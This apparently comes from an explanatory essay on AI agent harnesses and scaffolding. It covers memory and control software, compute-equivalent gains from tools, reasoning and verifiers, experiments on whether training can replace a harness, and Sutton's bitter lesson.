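Herd expected control and memory to strengthen each other. For example, if an agent fails to order a hairbrush, the control software first identifies which part of the task was difficult. If the agent couldn't complete the order, it searches its records for orders from similar websites. If the agent couldn't find a hairbrush, it looks for cases where a shop used another name for one.

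He said that with an ordinary chat model, the user acts as the executive function. She has the goal, writes the prompt, judges the output and decides whether to try again. This describes supervision well and explains why a harness might reduce it.

Herd had little evidence that his design would work. He acknowledged that Auto-GPT got stuck in loops and lost track of its goals, and his remedies, such as asking the model whether its recent steps seemed repetitive, were mostly untested. He also thought that a model alone could not stop to consider an important decision. Reasoning models now do this in their written steps, so training has taken over part of the control he assigned to software, though not the record of past events. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with its two harnesses shows how much the handling of earlier text can still matter.

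### When scale and engineering help each other

In their 2023 article in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra and Piper thought developers could combine scale with engineering. They called scale by far the biggest cause of progress up to then, and said engineering becomes more valuable as models grow. Writing out their reasoning helped only models above a certain size, and it helped the larger ones more. Cotra and Piper compared this to a scratchpad making a bigger difference to a genius mathematician than to a six-year-old.

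Additions that give a model room to use its abilities seem to help stronger models more. An addition that supplies a missing ability can instead help weaker models more. In Meta's experiment, reminders seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than the stronger Opus 4.6, which had fewer failures to prevent. Some parts of a firm's harness will therefore probably become more useful with the next model, while others become unnecessary.

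### What the additions are worth in training computation

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such additions by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training computation a model would need to get the same score without the addition. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to tools such as a calculator, beat GPT-3 on mathematics tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so the tools provided a gain of more than 20 on those tests.

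| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1× |
| Retrieval of similar text | Over 43 on one prediction test, less on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1× |
| Written reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Agent with subtasks, memory and retries | Over 10 on one programming test | None | About 80× |
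| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200× |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single one. They also warn that many additions help with only a narrow range of tasks, while larger pretraining tends to help with everything. We also can't multiply the gains from different additions, because a verifier may catch the same mistakes that a calculator prevents.

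The better route depends on how many people will use the model. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running, so training a model on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla was, takes as much computation as generating roughly 10 billion replies of 400 tokens. Training with 26 times as much computation would add the equivalent of another 260 billion replies. If parameters and text grow equally, the larger model also needs about 5 times as much computation per reply, whereas the verifier needs 200 times as much. The verifier therefore uses less computation in total for up to about 1.3 billion replies. A popular chatbot would soon pass that number, but one used by a single firm probably never would.

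Compute-equivalent gain doesn't suit episodic memory. The retrieval system in the table looked up text similar to the passage it was predicting, not records of its own work. No amount of pretraining on older text would reveal a fact such as Hartley's wish for euros, so the compute-equivalent gain for such a fact has no finite value.

Newer estimates mostly concern reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) found that o1's training and longer answers improved performance on a test of advanced science as much as using about 9 times GPT-4o's pretraining computation would have. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100, though about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the computation used in training. A comparison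 of Claude versions suggested that training and longer answers contributed about equally, whereas Ord attributes most of the gain to longer answers.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that all improvements made after pretraining together add about a threefold gain in efficiency each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that the value of a better method can depend on how much computation a developer already uses. The 2023 figures may therefore be too high or too low for today's much larger models.

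### Can training absorb a harness?

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, used very small models to test whether training could teach a model everything its harness does, which would make the harness only a temporary aid. One task was to write a sequence of correctly nested brackets. The harness used a verifier to score each step and sometimes made the model go back. The researchers recorded these runs and trained a second model of the same size to reproduce the whole process without the harness. The second model performed much worse than the original with its harness, however they varied the amount of data, its format and the length of training.

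Larger models did learn to do what the harness did without it. A model of the original size also learned this when the harness was simpler and only deleted a fixed number of tokens before trying again, though the model did less well on unfamiliar kinds of sequence. On an arithmetic task, a model trained to write out more steps matched and then outperformed a model with a search harness.

A road map helps explain why. Suppose a model can only answer whether a road directly joins two towns. A harness can still use it to find out whether a traveller can get from A to Z, by keeping one list of towns already reached and another of towns to try next. Without the harness, the model has to do the whole search itself. Gai and colleagues prove that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for every map if it writes only a very short chain of reasoning. The proof relies on a widely believed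 conjecture about which problems such networks can solve.

The same pattern appeared in competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B reached 43.6% with a harness that called it 85 times, while a copy trained to do the same work in a single response levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap. For this kind of search, a larger model, longer reasoning and a harness are partly interchangeable, because each supplies computation that a short answer from a small model lacks.

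### The bitter lesson and its limits

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument against hand-built parts in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use ever more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually did better. Sutton concluded that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered.

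Training may also replace some parts of today's harnesses. Herd sketched a rule that would make a model reconsider a decision if the decision's expected reward, minus the risk, plus the time pressure, came to less than 5. He admitted that this might be an insanely arbitrary way to decide. R1-Zero learned to reconsider without any such formula. Epoch AI expects developers to train agents to work together instead of relying on elaborate prompts. The harness built by hand for one ARC-AGI-3 game was useless on another.

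Sutton's lesson is about the long run, though, and a firm may recover the cost of a harness within months. The lesson also concerns parts that tell a model how to think, whereas a client's file only stores facts and a proof checker only tests the result. A better model might use both better, but it would still need the facts, and people would still want proof that its answer was right. Sutton also counted search among the methods that succeed, and many harnesses are simple ways of searching with a model.

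Reasoning training also depends on an added part, the software that grades the answers. DeepSeek used this software during training so that the model would need less checking afterwards. No program can tell a good answer from a bad one for most of Hartley's estimate, so people have to do the judging, either before release, when they rate examples for training, or afterwards, when an employee reviews the estimate.
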